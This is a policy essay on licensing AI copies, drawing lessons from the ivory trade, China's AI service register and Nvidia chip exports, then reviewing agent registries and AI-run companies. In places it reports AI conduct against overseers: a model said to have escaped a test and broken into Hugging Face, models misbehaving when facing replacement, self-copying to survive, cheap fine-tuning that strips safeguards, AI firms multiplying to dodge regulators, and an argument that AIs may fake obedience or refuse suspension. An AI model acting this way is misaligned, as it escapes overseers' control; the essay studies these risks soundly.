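The measure does not automatically rise when rangers search harder, since they should then find more carcasses of both poached elephants and elephants that died naturally. But PIKE understates changes in poaching. If rangers find 50 poached elephants and 100 that died naturally, PIKE is 33 per cent. If poachers then kill 66 per cent more elephants, PIKE rises only to 45 per cent.

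Hsiang and Sekar fitted a trend to the data from 2003 to 2013 and allowed both its level and its slope to change in 2008. They estimated that poaching jumped by about 66 per cent when CITES announced the sale, and that it may have grown about ten times as fast afterwards. In a separate dataset, seizures of ivory leaving Africa rose by about 71 per cent. They checked for other explanations but found no similar jump in natural deaths, Chinese or Japanese incomes, or China's trade with and investment in Africa.

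In the simplest economic theory, legal ivory should have lowered the price and made poaching less profitable. Hsiang and Sekar propose two mechanisms that could have outweighed this effect:

- **Concealment.** Smugglers could pass off poached ivory as part of the legal stock, which made it cheaper and safer to sell.
- **Stigma.** Official approval may have made ivory respectable, so that people who would have avoided a banned product began to buy it.

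It is hard to separate these mechanisms using the price data, but there is direct evidence of concealment. In *Making a Killing*, the International Fund for Animal Welfare, which opposes the ivory trade, describes sending investigators to 158 ivory shops and factories in five Chinese cities in 2011. They found that 101 had no licence and that 34 of the 57 licensed businesses broke the rules. Some sellers kept the identity card when they sold a carving so that they could reuse the card for an illegal piece.

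### Did the sale cause the poaching?

The statistician Fiona Underwood, who had analysed the same carcass data for CITES, published two critiques of the study. She objected that Hsiang and Sekar averaged PIKE across sites without accounting for the number of carcasses found at each. A site where one of two dead elephants had been poached then counts as much as a site where 100 of 200 had been, although the smaller sample is far less reliable. She also objected that their methods were better suited to normally distributed data than to proportions, many of which were 0 or 100 per cent. She argued that a model designed for such data gave no good evidence of a sudden jump in 2008.

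Hsiang and Sekar replied that their regression does not need normally distributed data to estimate an average change. They also defended giving sites equal weight, because counting each carcass equally would make the result describe a few sites with many carcasses more than the typical site. Both weightings are defensible, but a result that changes with the weighting is less secure.

Timing is another difficulty, because the auctions took place in October and November 2008, so any effect on that year's poaching had to come mainly from the announcement. The sale also affected the whole world market at once, so there is no unaffected group of elephants for comparison. With only eleven years of data, any other change around 2008, such as the global financial crisis, could produce a similar break.

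Later events do not settle the matter either. In the CITES data for Africa, PIKE peaked in 2011 and then declined, while Chinese shops kept selling legal ivory until the end of 2017. If legal ivory had been the main driver of poaching, one might have expected poaching to stay high while those shops were open. But other things also changed, including the price of ivory and government efforts to stop smugglers.

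Poaching grew for three years after the sale, but researchers still disagree about how much of that growth it caused. CITES's own monitoring reports have found no evidence that the sale raised or lowered poaching, while Hsiang and Sekar stand by their result. The claim that the sale caused a 66 per cent jump is doubtful, but there is also little support for the original hope that it would reduce poaching.

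### Heavy users and identical copies

A cap on AI copies would affect the largest operators first, much as the Dutch limits affected few players but a lot of money. Suppose that 990 operators want 100 copies each and another ten want 50,000 each. A cap of 1,000 copies per operator would restrict only those ten. If they all moved to illicit copies, 99 per cent of operators would still be in the licensed channel, but only 17 per cent of copies would be. A regulator that counted operators would think the scheme was working. In Uruguay, by contrast, most cannabis buyers stay well below the purchase cap, so the cap gives few of them a reason to leave the legal market.

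Large AI operators may be less willing to break the law than heavy gamblers. A Dutch gambler can switch to an illegal site in minutes and is unlikely to face punishment. A company running 50,000 copies has offices, staff and computing contracts, so it would have more to lose and be harder to hide. It might move abroad or lobby for a higher cap instead. It could also divide its copies among subsidiaries, as Dutch players divide their deposits among sites, unless the cap applied to all companies under the same owner combined.

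A soft cap like the Dutch one, which gamblers can exceed if they show that they can afford to lose more, could keep more heavy users in the licensed channel. An operator that needed more copies would have to pass stricter checks. This would limit total copying less, so a regulator would have to decide whether limiting the total mattered more than keeping large operators under supervision.

Unlicensed AI copies would probably be easier to hide among licensed ones than poached ivory was among legal ivory. Laboratories can often tell poached ivory from stockpiled ivory, even though shoppers cannot. In 2016, Thure Cerling and colleagues radiocarbon-dated seized tusks and found that about 90 per cent came from elephants that had died within the previous three years, so those tusks could not have come from the 2008 stockpile. Two copies of the same weights are identical, so examining the files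 could not show which one had a licence. An inspector would have to rely on something outside the file, such as a register entry or the machine's location.

The Chinese identity cards show how such a system can fail. An operator could register one copy and run ten under the same identifier, or keep using the identifier of a copy it had shut down. Unless inspectors can check that each entry matches exactly one running copy, a register may make illicit copies harder to detect than they would be without it.

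The risk also depends on which models the licence covers. If a provider keeps a model's weights in its own data centres, any copy found elsewhere is probably stolen. Once customers may lawfully run the same model on their own machines, finding a copy outside those data centres no longer suggests theft.

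## Licensed channels already used in AI: service registration in China and chip exports

No government licenses AI copies, but two existing schemes are similar enough to learn from. China requires public AI services to register, and the United States decides which advanced chips companies may sell to China. Both schemes combine a legal channel with a ban that some people ignore.

### China's register of AI services

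Since March 2022, China has required companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion to file them with the authorities and carry out a safety assessment (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). Interim measures extended similar duties to generative AI in August 2023.

Services must file if they have "public opinion attributes" or the capability for "social mobilisation", in the translation given by Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). That includes most chatbots open to the public. A company that runs a model only for its own staff does not have to file.

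A provider completes a national filing for its service. An application that calls a model someone else has filed needs a simpler registration with the local regulator. Operators must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Before filing, the provider tests the service against a technical standard from 2024. In a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions, 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should not answer. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the Chinese measures apply to open and closed models alike but pay less attention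 to testing for unexpected abilities. A filing number is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could copy itself.

The register has grown quickly. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and those for 2026 from the regulator's notice:

| Date | Services with a national filing | Applications registered locally |
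|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, the number of applications registered under the simpler procedure more than doubled, while the number of filed services rose by two-thirds. Developers who build on a filed model leave most of the testing to its provider, which may make it easier for them to comply with the law.

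Each entry represents one service, however many copies of the model are running. Of the 133 services that completed a filing in September and October 2026, three run on mobile phones, so each phone using one may hold its own copy of a model.

### How many services are unregistered?

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration started a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists compliance with registration among the things the campaign would examine. By early July the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

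Those 14,000 products and the 2,200 entries on the register do not show what share of Chinese AI services is illicit. The campaign also targeted weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material, and the regulator published no separate count for failure to register, so the 14,000 could include registered services. "Dealt with" is also broader than "removed". Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that penalties for AI products in the campaign's second phase ranged from warnings and fines to closure, and that the authorities dealt with over 2,400 more websites and apps in that phase, mostly for harmful content.

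Many of these products are also very small, and some of the offending agents were characters that users could chat with on a larger platform. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Shanghai alone took down about 2,700 non-compliant agents in 2025. The first phase of that year's national campaign dealt with about 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. The fourfold rise to 14,000 a year later could mean that violations became more common, or that inspectors worked harder or counted more kinds of product.

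There is also no good estimate of how many services should be on the register. China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*, but many of them presumably sell to other businesses or have not launched anything. The regulator could estimate the illicit share by checking the filing numbers of a random sample of public AI services. It would have to check against the register that each number belonged to the service using it, since an operator could use someone else's, as Chinese ivory sellers reused identity cards.

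The register probably affects services that need a mainstream distributor. Huawei, for example, now checks AI filings when it reviews apps for its store, so an unregistered app risks losing access to the store's customers, which gives commercial developers a strong reason to file. The register does not affect someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model at home, because that person has no public service to register and needs no app store.

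### Banned chips and licensed chips

The American scheme controls hardware. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly those of Nvidia, the leading designer. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes how restricted chips still reach Chinese users, for example through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had broken up the network. The same month, the government decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China legally. In August 2025 it had allowed sales of weaker chips in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

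The H200s went to China through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deliveries were slow to start, and Stan (2026) reported the first ones in late August 2026 in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the following quarter, then stopped shipping them although it still had American approval (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

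Chinese companies have also been able to lawfully rent chips they could not buy, provided that the chips were in overseas data centres and neither their owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

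The smuggling estimates rely on indirect evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Grunewald draws on company audits and press reports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives its figure in units of electrical power. That figure is about fifteen times the power that the $2.5 billion of servers in another suspected smuggling case, in Thailand, would need to run.

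| What the figure covers | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s that entered China (Grunewald) | About 40,000 chips | December 2025 to early November 2026 |
| The Justice Department's case | At least $160 million | October 2024 to May 2025 |
| Gap in Malaysian trade records (Juniewicz) | About $3 billion | 2024–25 |
| Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not find in its first audit | About 50,000 chips | Imported from 2023 to November 2025 |
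| Shipments that a Megaspeed executive allegedly helped arrange | About 240,000 chips, $7.5 billion | Not stated |
| Restricted chips that ended up in China (Nanos and colleagues) | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Not stated |

The figures for illicit chips overlap, so they cannot be added together, and some are contested. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the missing chips after visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. The 240,000 figure comes from two anonymous people who know the executive.

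The licensed figure may be too low. Grunewald published it six days before Nvidia disclosed its $2.4 billion of sales, and together the two figures imply a price of $60,000 a chip. Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 a chip, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy roughly 70,000 chips. Even so, the licensed channel was probably smaller than the smuggling it competed with.

### Did legal sales reduce smuggling?

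There is no good evidence yet that legal sales reduced smuggling. Licensed deliveries lasted about three months, and nearly all the dated smuggling estimates are for earlier years. The Justice Department's case, for instance, ended before anyone could legally buy an H200 in China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. His testimony shows that legal sales had not ended smuggling, but smuggling might still have fallen.

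The illicit share of imports would be a misleading measure here, as it is elsewhere. If smugglers had brought in 240,000 chips and the licences then added 40,000 legal ones without displacing any smuggled ones, the illicit share would fall from 100 to 86 per cent, even though China would have just as many smuggled chips and 40,000 more chips in total.

There are reasons to think the licences mostly added to the supply of chips rather than replacing smuggled ones. The H200 is from an older generation of Nvidia chips, so companies that wanted the newest ones still had to smuggle them or rent them abroad. Chinese developers were also short of computing power, so a firm that obtained legal chips could use them alongside its illicit ones. But smugglers' customers who specifically wanted H200s would have had good reason to switch, since legal chips come with a warranty and no risk of seizure. It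 is unknown how many such customers there were.

The Chinese government also limited how far licensed chips replaced illicit ones. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry. A US licence cannot draw buyers out of the illicit market if their own government discourages them from using it. A country that licensed AI copies might have a similar problem with foreign operators.

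Rhodium Group modelled two possible American policies. Under the first, the United States would strictly enforce its controls on smuggling and overseas rental and withdraw the H200 licences, and its lead over China in computing power in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. This estimate combines the measures, so we cannot tell from it how much the licences alone add to Chinese supply. Under the second, the government would allow Chinese firms to rent computing power from the large American cloud companies. Rhodium Group argues that either policy first requires closing the "back doors" of smuggling and unregulated rental. A Chinese firm has little reason to accept an American cloud company's supervision while it can rent the same chips from a lightly regulated company in Malaysia.

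The government has since begun to close them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting overseas chips to Chinese AI developers and required licences for exports to five more countries with a high risk of diversion. It also placed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named. H200 shipments were halted in the same month, so Chinese firms lost much of their lawful access at once. If legal access had been displacing smuggling, smuggling should now increase, as piracy of NBC's programmes did when they left iTunes. But stricter enforcement should reduce smuggling, so the two effects will be difficult to separate.

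Smugglers can't make Nvidia chips themselves, so every smuggled chip comes from Nvidia's lawful supply, and the company and its regulators can look for the source among its customers. But anyone who obtains leaked model weights can copy them without a supplier. Governments may therefore find it easier to limit the machines that illicit copies run on than the copies themselves.

### Gomes's argument about displacement

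Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites chip smuggling as one argument against restricting open-weight models. He argues that restriction alone pushes people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and tools that nobody monitors. More of them stay where auditors can see them, he says, if restriction comes with a "governed alternative", meaning a lawful and supervised way to get much the same thing, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. He would prefer to leave the weights open and build the safeguards into the chips.

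This case for a licensed channel is clear and plausible, but his evidence is weaker than his argument. Most of it concerns what happens under a restriction, and none of it compares restrictions that offer an alternative with those that don't.

| Evidence | What it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The $160 million smuggling case | Some buyers evade a ban | Whether a legal supply would have stopped them |
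| DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite chip controls | Controls did not prevent a capable model | Whether the controls moved anyone out of a supervised channel |
| Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted over two million by 2025 | Open models are popular and hard to police | A restriction, since sharing them was legal |
| 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff used prohibited AI tools | Workplace bans leak | Results for firms with and without an approved tool |

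The workplace survey by the consultancy Gartner comes closest to testing his claim. The claim would be supported if employees used prohibited chatbots less in firms that provided an approved one than in firms that simply banned them. Researchers would need to account for other differences between the firms, since those that buy an approved tool may also have the staff keenest on AI. The published figure also combines firms that had evidence of prohibited use with firms that only suspected it, and it concerns public chatbots, most of which don't involve users copying weights.

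Gomes concedes that people who specifically want to evade oversight would still do so even if a restriction came with a governed alternative. If they are also the people most likely to misuse a model, the alternative could attract most users and still not prevent most of the harm.

He also argues that restricting weights misses the main weakness, which is that people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on a few examples). He cites an experiment in which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through the company's own service, for less than 20 cents. The experiment shows that hosting a model is not enough to keep it safe, but a host can inspect the training examples customers send and close their accounts.

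Licence terms give the developer of an open-weight model no comparable control. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. They favour a tiered system in which developers would release weights openly only after showing they could keep the risks acceptable.

### The American dispute over Chinese models

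On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best public models from earlier in the year. Six days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built it by distillation, training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable, and had used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026).

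Anthropic had previously accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so each could have looked like an ordinary customer's. If the accusations are right, some of Kimi K3's ability leaked from a lawful hosted service, and anyone can now download the model.

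American companies quickly opposed a ban. On 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter against it. The letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others published their own letter two days later. Nvidia has a financial interest in open models because it sells the chips that people run them on.

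In an article for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras argues that the government should punish fraud and theft and leave the models alone. He cites a case from July, when an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. A ban on Chinese models would have made this illegal. A licensed channel could have helped only if it gave vetted defenders access to a model with fewer restrictions.

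Stout adds that the government may lack the power to impose such a ban. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict exports to it but would not stop an American from downloading its model. An order under the main emergency-powers statute would face an exemption for informational materials, which courts cited when they blocked parts of the restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes the strongest case for limits on open models. In MacCarthy (2026), *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, he calls a general ban on them a terrible idea, but wants open and closed models to pass the same safety review and the government to outlaw those that fail. This would in effect license models and ban unlicensed ones.

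MacCarthy rejects the usual objection that only law-abiding people would obey a ban. Most users get model weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. A banned model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary businesses would avoid it. He accepts that American law could not reach foreign hosts and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them.

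His argument is stronger for very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, about the memory of ten H200 chips. Few people own such a machine, so a rule that bound cloud companies would stop most Americans from running the model. The rule would do much less to stop people from running small models. Gomes notes that Alibaba's Qwen team released compact models in February 2026 with official instructions for running them locally, and a person who has downloaded one can run it without Hugging Face or a cloud company.

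Providers in China must file before they open a service to the public, so a refusal can keep the service from launching. The American review programme that MacCarthy criticises was voluntary and, as of August 2026, apparently left out open-weight models. If reviewers found a serious danger in one of these models only after its release, it would be too late to block the copies people had already downloaded.

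## Proposals to register every AI copy

China's register lists AI services, not the copies running behind them. Legal scholars have proposed registers that would list individual AI agents, including those that other agents create. The most detailed proposal is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They plan simulations to measure how much harm it would prevent, so its benefits are still untested.

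Governments have taken only small steps toward registering AI copies. The EU's AI Act requires providers to register certain high-risk systems in a database, but the entry covers the system and its provider, not what the system does once it is running. According to Blycha and colleagues, Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents, and a draft law in Vietnam would link the electronic identity of software to its owner.

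AULA is meant to ensure that somebody answers for whatever an agent does. At present, whoever deployed an agent may deny having foreseen its actions, or may have died, gone out of business or concealed their identity, leaving nobody to sue.

### How a copy would get its entry

Suppose that an airline's agent wants to make 40 copies of itself to rebook passengers after a storm. Under AULA, this would happen in five steps:

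1. **Policy check.** Software called a "legal interlock" compares the request with the airline's replication policy. The policy fixes how many copies the agent may make, for what purpose, on which machines, and whether those copies may make copies of their own. It can also require a person's approval.
2. **Registration.** Each copy gets a "child entry" under the entry of the agent that made it. The chain of entries leads back to the airline, which is legally responsible.
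3. **Credential.** The copy receives a digital credential that proves its authority and expires after a set period. Its permissions cannot exceed those of the agent that made it, and the policy also limits its spending.
4. **Supervision.** The interlock checks the copy's actions against its permissions. It can allow an action, block it or refer it to a person.
5. **Retirement or revocation.** The system shuts the copy down once its task is complete. If the airline withdraws the original agent's authority sooner, the credentials of all its descendants stop working too.

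The airline makes the important decisions when it writes the policy, because agents can create copies faster than anyone could review them. The copies can still refer doubtful cases to a person, but 40 copies might refer more cases than one person can read. AULA therefore limits the group's total referrals. When the group exceeds its limit, the system suspends further copying or narrows the agents' permissions until the person has caught up. An agent cannot approve a request from a copy it made.

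This gives a fairly precise meaning to the human approval that most proposed bans on self-replication would require. The airline has explicitly approved up to a set number of copies for a specific purpose. That would probably satisfy the example in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which requires authorisation. It might not satisfy the IDAIS scientists, who also want a person to assist with the copying, because nobody at the airline takes part once the policy is in place.

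AULA does not cap the number of copies. A government can set minimum requirements for each class of agent, but the deploying company writes the rest of its policy. Unless the law set a maximum, the airline could authorise 40,000 copies as easily as 40. Blycha and colleagues are wary of stricter controls and list burdensome licensing among the risks that could drive AI development abroad. They stress that their scheme registers agents in use and does not require permission to release a model.

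The register also covers only agents that act, so a copy of the weights stored on a disk would have no entry until somebody ran it. If an operator ran ten copies under one credential, the credential's spending limit would at least apply to all ten together.

### Refusing unregistered agents

AULA depends on businesses and public bodies to turn unregistered agents away. Under this "admission rule", a bank or an airline would check an agent's credential before dealing with it. A copy made outside the register would have no valid credential, so it could not open an account with, or rent a server from, any firm that applied the rule. It could not use the agent that made it as a go-between either, because that agent's interlock would block its requests.

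Blycha and colleagues concede that none of this would stop someone from copying an open-weight model onto hardware outside the scheme. The rule would only reduce what the copy could obtain from participating firms. It also would not stop an agent from breaking into other people's devices to get computing power without dealing with anyone.

Proponents expect the reduction in harm to be proportional to the share of agents registered. That seems optimistic, because the operators who register first are likely to be those who cause the least trouble. If 90 per cent of agents were registered but the other 10 per cent caused 80 per cent of the harm, the register could prevent at most 20 per cent of the harm. An illicit copy could also run if even one cloud company didn't check credentials.

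The rule could still make illicit copies less useful. A business that wants agents to buy supplies, file tax returns or negotiate with customers would gain little from agents that most firms refuse to deal with. The rule would matter much less to a criminal who wants a model to write malicious software on a private machine, because that work does not involve a bank.

Blycha and colleagues want governments to require registration before agents are widely used. An agent that registers late has no record of who authorised its earlier actions, and nobody can trace the copies it has already made.

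### Rewards for registering

Kevin Werbach's *Agents, Inc.* (2026) relies more on rewards. As Blycha and colleagues summarise it, his scheme has three tiers, modelled on company law:

| Tier | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier that makes the agent visible to the legal system |
| Standard | A record of the agent's function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, in return for legal protections |
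| Full | A surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and an agreed procedure for resolving disputes |

Werbach's scheme acts mainly after something has gone wrong, through liability and the bond, whereas AULA's interlock is supposed to block a forbidden action before it happens. Werbach's scheme is probably simpler to introduce because it does not require every firm to install the same kind of software.

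However, the legal protections could encourage too much copying. Suppose each copy does an expected $100 of harm a year, but the protections cap the operator's liability at $40. The operator would profit from a copy that earned $60 a year, even though the copy did $40 more harm than good. Regulators could avoid this by offering other rewards, such as faster dispute resolution, or by requiring a bond large enough to cover the harm.

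Without some reward, operators may have good reasons to stay off a register, because registration makes them easier to find and sue. Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that liability for an agent may depend on how much its operator controls it, so an operator could escape liability by controlling its agent less. A register that documents the operator's control would then work against the operator.

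Firms may also hesitate to apply the admission rule. A bank that turns away unregistered agents loses their business to banks that accept them, so each bank has a reason to wait for the others. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) conclude that voluntary adoption of their registration scheme would be insufficient, and they discuss legal mandates. A mandate that applied to all banks at once would solve this problem, but it would do less about operators who already intend to break the law.

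### Companies owned by people and run by AI

Arbel and colleagues start with how hard it is to say what counts as one AI. In their opening story, set in 2030, an AI app starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a home's internet connection. The copies work with agents from other companies, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the rest admits authorising the change.

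A register of every copy might help the FBI find out what happened, but it would have to record an enormous number of short-lived agents. If a million households ran that app on the same morning, the register would need 17 million new entries.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. "Thin" identity links an AI's actions to a human, as AULA also aims to do. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the unit responsible. They think the law needs both because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews.

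One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp can hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its human owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can grant narrower permissions to other agents. Without the certificate, no agent can legally make a contract for the company or spend its money.

The AI manager needs the company's money and computing power to achieve its goals, so Arbel and colleagues argue that it will be careful about giving other agents, including its own copies, access to them. It will test new agents and audit their work, because one with different goals might steal the company's assets or get the company sued. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that do this badly to run out of resources and disappear.

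Suppose an A-corp has $1 million and a new copy would bring in $500, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the copy would steal everything it could reach. If the copy had access to the full $1 million, the expected loss would be $1,000, so a sensible manager would not create it. If the copy could spend only $10,000, the expected loss would be $10, and creating it would be worthwhile. The manager therefore has a strong reason to limit each copy's powers but only a weak reason to limit the number of copies, so an A-corp might run thousands of copies with small budgets.

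A regulator that listed A-corps would not know how many copies each was running. That may be acceptable if the aim is to find somebody to pay for damage, but the regulator would not be able to enforce a cap on the number of copies.

A copy that escaped from an A-corp without the certificate would lose access to its assets and could trade only with people who didn't check for a certificate. This would make illicit copying less attractive to an AI system that needed money or rented computers, but it would be less of a deterrent to one that could steal what it needed.

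The threat of a lawsuit also works only if the company has something to lose. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, but a car that owned nothing couldn't pay. Likewise, an A-corp with $1 million in assets could lose only that $1 million if it caused a $50 million disaster, so it has little financial reason to prevent the other $49 million in harm.

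### What if the companies multiply?

Politicians have begun to consider companies with even less human involvement. In June 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina called for "non-human corporations" run entirely by AI agents (Landymore, 2026, *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI*). Delaware, where many American companies are registered, is exploring a type of company that a single AI agent could run.

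The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that such companies would help to disempower humans. Companies already have many of the rights of people, including the right to spend money on American elections, and Hoel points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026) that an AI running a company would inherit these rights. He adds that if AI systems could vote, they could soon outvote humans by copying themselves. A register has the same problem, because anything the law grants to each registered copy or company, such as a spending allowance or a limit on liability, becomes a reward for creating more of them.

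*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes one of Hoel and Aguirre's scenarios, in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When regulators pursue one company, the group challenges them in court, moves its assets to sister companies and sets up new ones. Nobody can go to prison, so a company may break the law whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine.

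In an example with invented figures, each of a thousand companies makes $200,000 from fraud and immediately sends it elsewhere. Regulators catch one company in ten and seize the $50,000 it has left. The expected penalty is $5,000 per company, so together the companies would come out about $195 million ahead. Alexander and Simon (2026) note in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that a government can dissolve a company at its discretion, but dissolving one achieves little if the others carry on with the same software and money.

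Revocation under AULA would not necessarily solve this problem, because it applies only to the copies that the register lists as an agent's descendants. If each company registered its agents separately, under a different person's name, the entries would not show that they belonged together.

A bond would be more effective. In the example, if each company had to post a $1.95 million bond and forfeit it when caught, the expected penalty would rise to $200,000 and eliminate the profit. But a bond that large would exclude many honest small businesses. Regulators could require a smaller one if they caught more offenders, or if they treated companies under common control as one, provided they could discover who controlled them.

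Hoel and Aguirre want a human to control every AI system. Markovic reports that they would require each company to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it. They also want a national register that links each agent to a human supervisor through an identifier like a licence plate, and they want courts to be able to read the records of agents' decisions. They therefore agree with Blycha and colleagues about registration. Their disagreement with Arbel and colleagues is about whether AI systems should run companies at all.

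Having a human owner might answer some of their objections, because an A-corp would not be a company without people, and the owner could be liable for harm that he or she could reasonably have prevented. But an owner doesn't necessarily control the company. An investor who never checks what the AI manager is doing may be able to show that it was impossible to intervene.

Both approaches are vulnerable to people who take money to pose as the responsible human. Markovic says that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how to stop this. If people would lend their names for $1,000 each, hiring one for each of the thousand companies in the example would cost $1 million, a small part of the proceeds. The risk of prison would raise the price but probably wouldn't deter everyone, especially in countries that don't extradite.

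A registrar could look for anyone responsible for an implausible number of agents and limit how many each person may supervise. During an inspection, it could also ask supervisors to explain what an agent does or to shut it down. These checks would catch a careless front, but a better-prepared one could get the answers from the AI system and shut the agent down when asked.

### What would an AI system gain from registering?

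Operators may respond to fines and access to markets, but a system that copies itself without being asked is not choosing between legal and illegal suppliers. If such a system has goals of its own, however, a lawful route might attract it by offering something it would otherwise copy itself to get.

Survival is the most obvious reason a model might copy itself. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. A model that would copy itself only to avoid deletion has less reason to do so if it believes its developer's promise to keep its weights.

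The promise offers much less to a system that wants to keep running, because its preserved weights may sit unused on a disk for decades. A system trying to finish a task or acquire money gains nothing from being stored. Preservation also makes security harder, because the developer has to protect a growing collection of old models from theft.

Wulf Kaal, a law professor, examines a similar problem in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026). He argues that an agent with a good reputation may do better to accept a temporary pause than to resist, if most of what it wants can wait and it would lose that reputation when caught. The prospect of an indefinite pause weakens this incentive and can reverse it. Preserving a model's weights without promising to run it again looks a lot like an indefinite pause.

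A register could hold such a reputation, but someone would have to decide whether copies share it. If all 40 of the airline's copies shared one reputation, each would have reason to watch the others, much as the agents in an A-corp guard its money. But if every copy started with a clean record, a system that had ruined its reputation could escape it by making another copy.

Alexander and Simon consider what the law should do if future AI systems qualify as persons with a right to continued existence. They conclude that American law would still allow a compulsory off-switch in almost every case relevant to safety, as long as it only suspended the system and stored both its weights and its state. Storing the state could matter to an agent that had built up long memories, because the weights alone would not restore them. They take no position on whether anyone should build such systems.

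*Against Coercion* (2026) argues for much stronger AI rights. It says AI systems have reason to fake obedience and plan a takeover if they must accept human values but cannot claim the protection of those values. It proposes giving them legal personhood and protection from any interference they have not consented to. A system with that protection could refuse an audit or a suspension, so a regulator could not enforce a copying licence against it.

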